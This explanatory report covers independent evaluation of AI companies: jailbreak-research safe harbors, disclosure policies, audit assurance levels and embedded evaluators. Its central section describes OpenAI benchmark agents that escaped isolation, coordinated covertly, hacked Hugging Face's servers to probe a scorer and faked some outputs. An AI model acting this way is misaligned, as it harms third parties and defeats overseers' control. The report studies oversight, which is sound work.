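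The US Copyright Office was less receptive, and in October 2024 it refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from Section 1201, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Several of the paper's authors had supported the request. In a letter, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a group that included them and the Hacking Policy Council, cited the many signatures on an open letter as a sign that legal uncertainty was discouraging research.

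The Copyright Office found too little evidence that Section 1201 itself was deterring researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, attributed their problems to "third-party control of online platforms", as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had favored an exemption.

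*US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports some reassurance for researchers: the Office said that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201. But this is not an exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal. If Perlmutter was right about the cause, the technical safe harbor matters more than the copyright part of the legal one, because changing copyright law would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

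### From protection to reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by more than 30 researchers led by Longpre, addresses what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes that companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. It also proposes a standard report form that would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank, and rules of good faith borrowed from cybersecurity, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

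In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a working tool that prepares one report for all the developers a flaw affects. The same attack often works on several companies' models, and reporting it to a dozen organizations separately can take a day or more. At its launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It also can't protect the person who files the report.

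### The companies' terms in 2026

The largest AI companies still haven't adopted the full proposal. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and allows the company to suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, contains a safe harbor, but it leaves the judgment of good faith to the company's "sole determination" and excludes red teaming of the company's models. On the same page, Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. Anyone who sends one may therefore be admitting to a breach of the usage policy, with no clear promise of protection.

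OpenAI opened a public bounty program in March 2026 for safety flaws, such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in occasional private campaigns, which researchers must apply to join (OpenAI, 2026).

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google says a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because they take long-term work to fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Both authors have a stake in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

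Where OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, they require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it works, but much less once it has stopped working. A tester bound by such an agreement could find that a system card overstates a safeguard and be unable to tell anyone.

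Anthropic has since taken a different approach to jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, it set up a channel for reporting them that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same flaw to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the risk from biological or chemical weapons is hardly smaller.

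Companies that want to go further can adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, agreeing not to sue over good-faith research and to exempt it from conflicting terms of use. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, launched the safe harbor in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice contains a promise close to the one Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers a narrower group. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those in the 2024 proposal. Companies normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the companies choose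 these evaluators from applicants, so someone like Southen would still have no protection.

### Released models only

Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to models that are already public. Protected testers would still have only black-box access, so they could show that a safeguard fails but not that it always works. That is enough to challenge many claims about a model's behavior. For example, if Anthropic's card described Fable's biology safeguard as robust and a researcher got past it with ordinary prompts, the researcher could publish the result after the agreed delay, and others could repeat the test. The researcher could not test Mythos this way without Anthropic's approval.

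Uninvited researchers mostly cannot check claims about training. Southen's pictures are a partial exception, because a model that almost exactly reproduces a still from a film was very probably trained on it. But no set of outputs could show that a company had left something out of the training data. A safe harbor for users also would not let anyone see how a company's staff use an unreleased model.

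## Evaluators working inside AI companies

To learn how a company uses its unreleased models, someone has to look inside the company. Miles Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot replace this access. Many details that matter for safety and security are legitimately confidential, and most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway.

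Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. Risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and how a company makes decisions, so a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. An auditor therefore can't establish that a company is safe by testing one model.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits deserve more confidence than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusions are worth:

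- **AAL-1** is the best that auditors were achieving in January 2026. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for every company whose models are within about a year of the best.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
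- **AAL-3** would leave auditors with fewer assumptions to take for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Even an audit at the recommended level cannot rule out that a company has deceived its auditors. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions change.

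Several of the paper's authors work for Apollo Research, Transluce or METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. All three groups now have agreements to work inside AI companies.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software vulnerability to retrieve data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many of the agents had impossible tasks.

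OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. The agents soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

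Pre-release tests of a finished model could hardly have caught this. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before release. The attack also depended on hundreds of agents sharing one poorly isolated system, conditions that a test of a single agent would not have recreated. On June 26, the day METR published its summary of the Sol evaluation, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to the package store.

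### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days on site over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which came to about $400,000.

The agreement limited the evaluators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

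The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good the company's investigation and planned fixes were. It also excluded everything after July 13, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. Readers deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next system card would probably care more about the excluded questions than about some of the seven.

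The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators too little material. During the first visit, it provided about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned), selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for each message's writer in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of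 the activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts for the third visit. In a new sample of 100 messages, agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The extra data changed the findings. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. If they had made only the single two-day visit that OpenAI originally planned, the published account would have missed most of the relevant activity.

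Other auditors could also compare a company's data with a second record instead of taking the company's word that the data are complete. But both records here came from OpenAI, so this check is better at catching careless omissions than deliberate falsification.

The agents had also faked some of the outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

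OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls during editing and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

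OpenAI published its own account the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not set out to confirm it, so their report is not an endorsement of it. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, METR announced in October.

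### The autumn agreements

METR had already tried a version of this arrangement in a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. As a precedent, Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

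More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
2. Companies should admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements.
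3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

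The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also leaders of groups that do this kind of evaluation and stand to gain from more of it.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

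| | The letter's conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and scope | Access like that of highly privileged staff, covering models, incidents, training, deployment and safeguards | Employee-like access for six people, who carry out risk assessments | Each group works within an agreed scope |
| Choice of evaluators | Several independent organizations | Anthropic chose METR and gives its other evaluators less access | OpenAI chose all four |
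| Publication | Full editorial control, with limited and temporary redactions | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The groups publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

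OpenAI comes closer to the letter's second condition because it admits four organizations with different specialties. Anthropic's offer to METR looks closer to the fifth condition. It gives broader access than the Hugging Face investigators had, and could plausibly support an audit at AAL-2. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, so they keep some of the power that Longpre and colleagues objected to in researcher access programs, where a company can favor friendly applicants.

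### The dispute over publication

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. By contrast, Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

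The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators could take what they learned to a rival. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it harder for evaluators to have the private conversations with staff that the letter calls for. The ban on working at two companies would be easier to justify, though it could make it harder for the same experts to compare the companies.

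Anthropic also cites security as a reason for not publishing everything, since some of the information could help malicious actors. Leaks are a plausible risk. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Someone stole a key for using public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

A trade secret may also be the best evidence about a risk. If a company has found a way to train models much faster, its rivals would like to know how, and so would anyone trying to judge how soon its models might become dangerous. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

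*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic ended up without a veto. But a company that can't block a report can still remove much of the evidence from it, as METR's first large report on Anthropic soon showed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, which are separate from its system cards, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. One section covers automated R&D, the use of AI to develop better AI.

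In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion of one section. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published an updated review that anticipated the changes. This is probably the clearest case so far of an outside evaluator getting a company to correct its published reasoning.

METR then had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of this work happened before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it's only a partial test of the new arrangement.

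METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. The estimate draws on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

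Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speedup in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false on these figures, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it, and people who could read only the public version had no way of knowing that.

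METR also disagreed in part with Anthropic's overall assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which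 a system card's readers often don't. But they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence implies, and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges (2026) disputes that trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before METR's reports on Anthropic's summer models came out. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that apply to accountants.

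METR has some protection against financial pressure. It takes no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for these assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its published disagreements with Anthropic also suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it sees.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away after a critical report. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably withdraw the access that made METR's findings possible. METR could still complain in public.

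Access alone also doesn't produce evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But her point fits the Hugging Face investigation, whose investigators learned how incomplete their data were only because they devised a way to measure the gaps.

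Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them.

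In one test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could determine how that test related to the model's training. But even OpenAI's own staff may not be able to answer the scientific question of whether the model would stay within its limits on a long task among hundreds of other agents.
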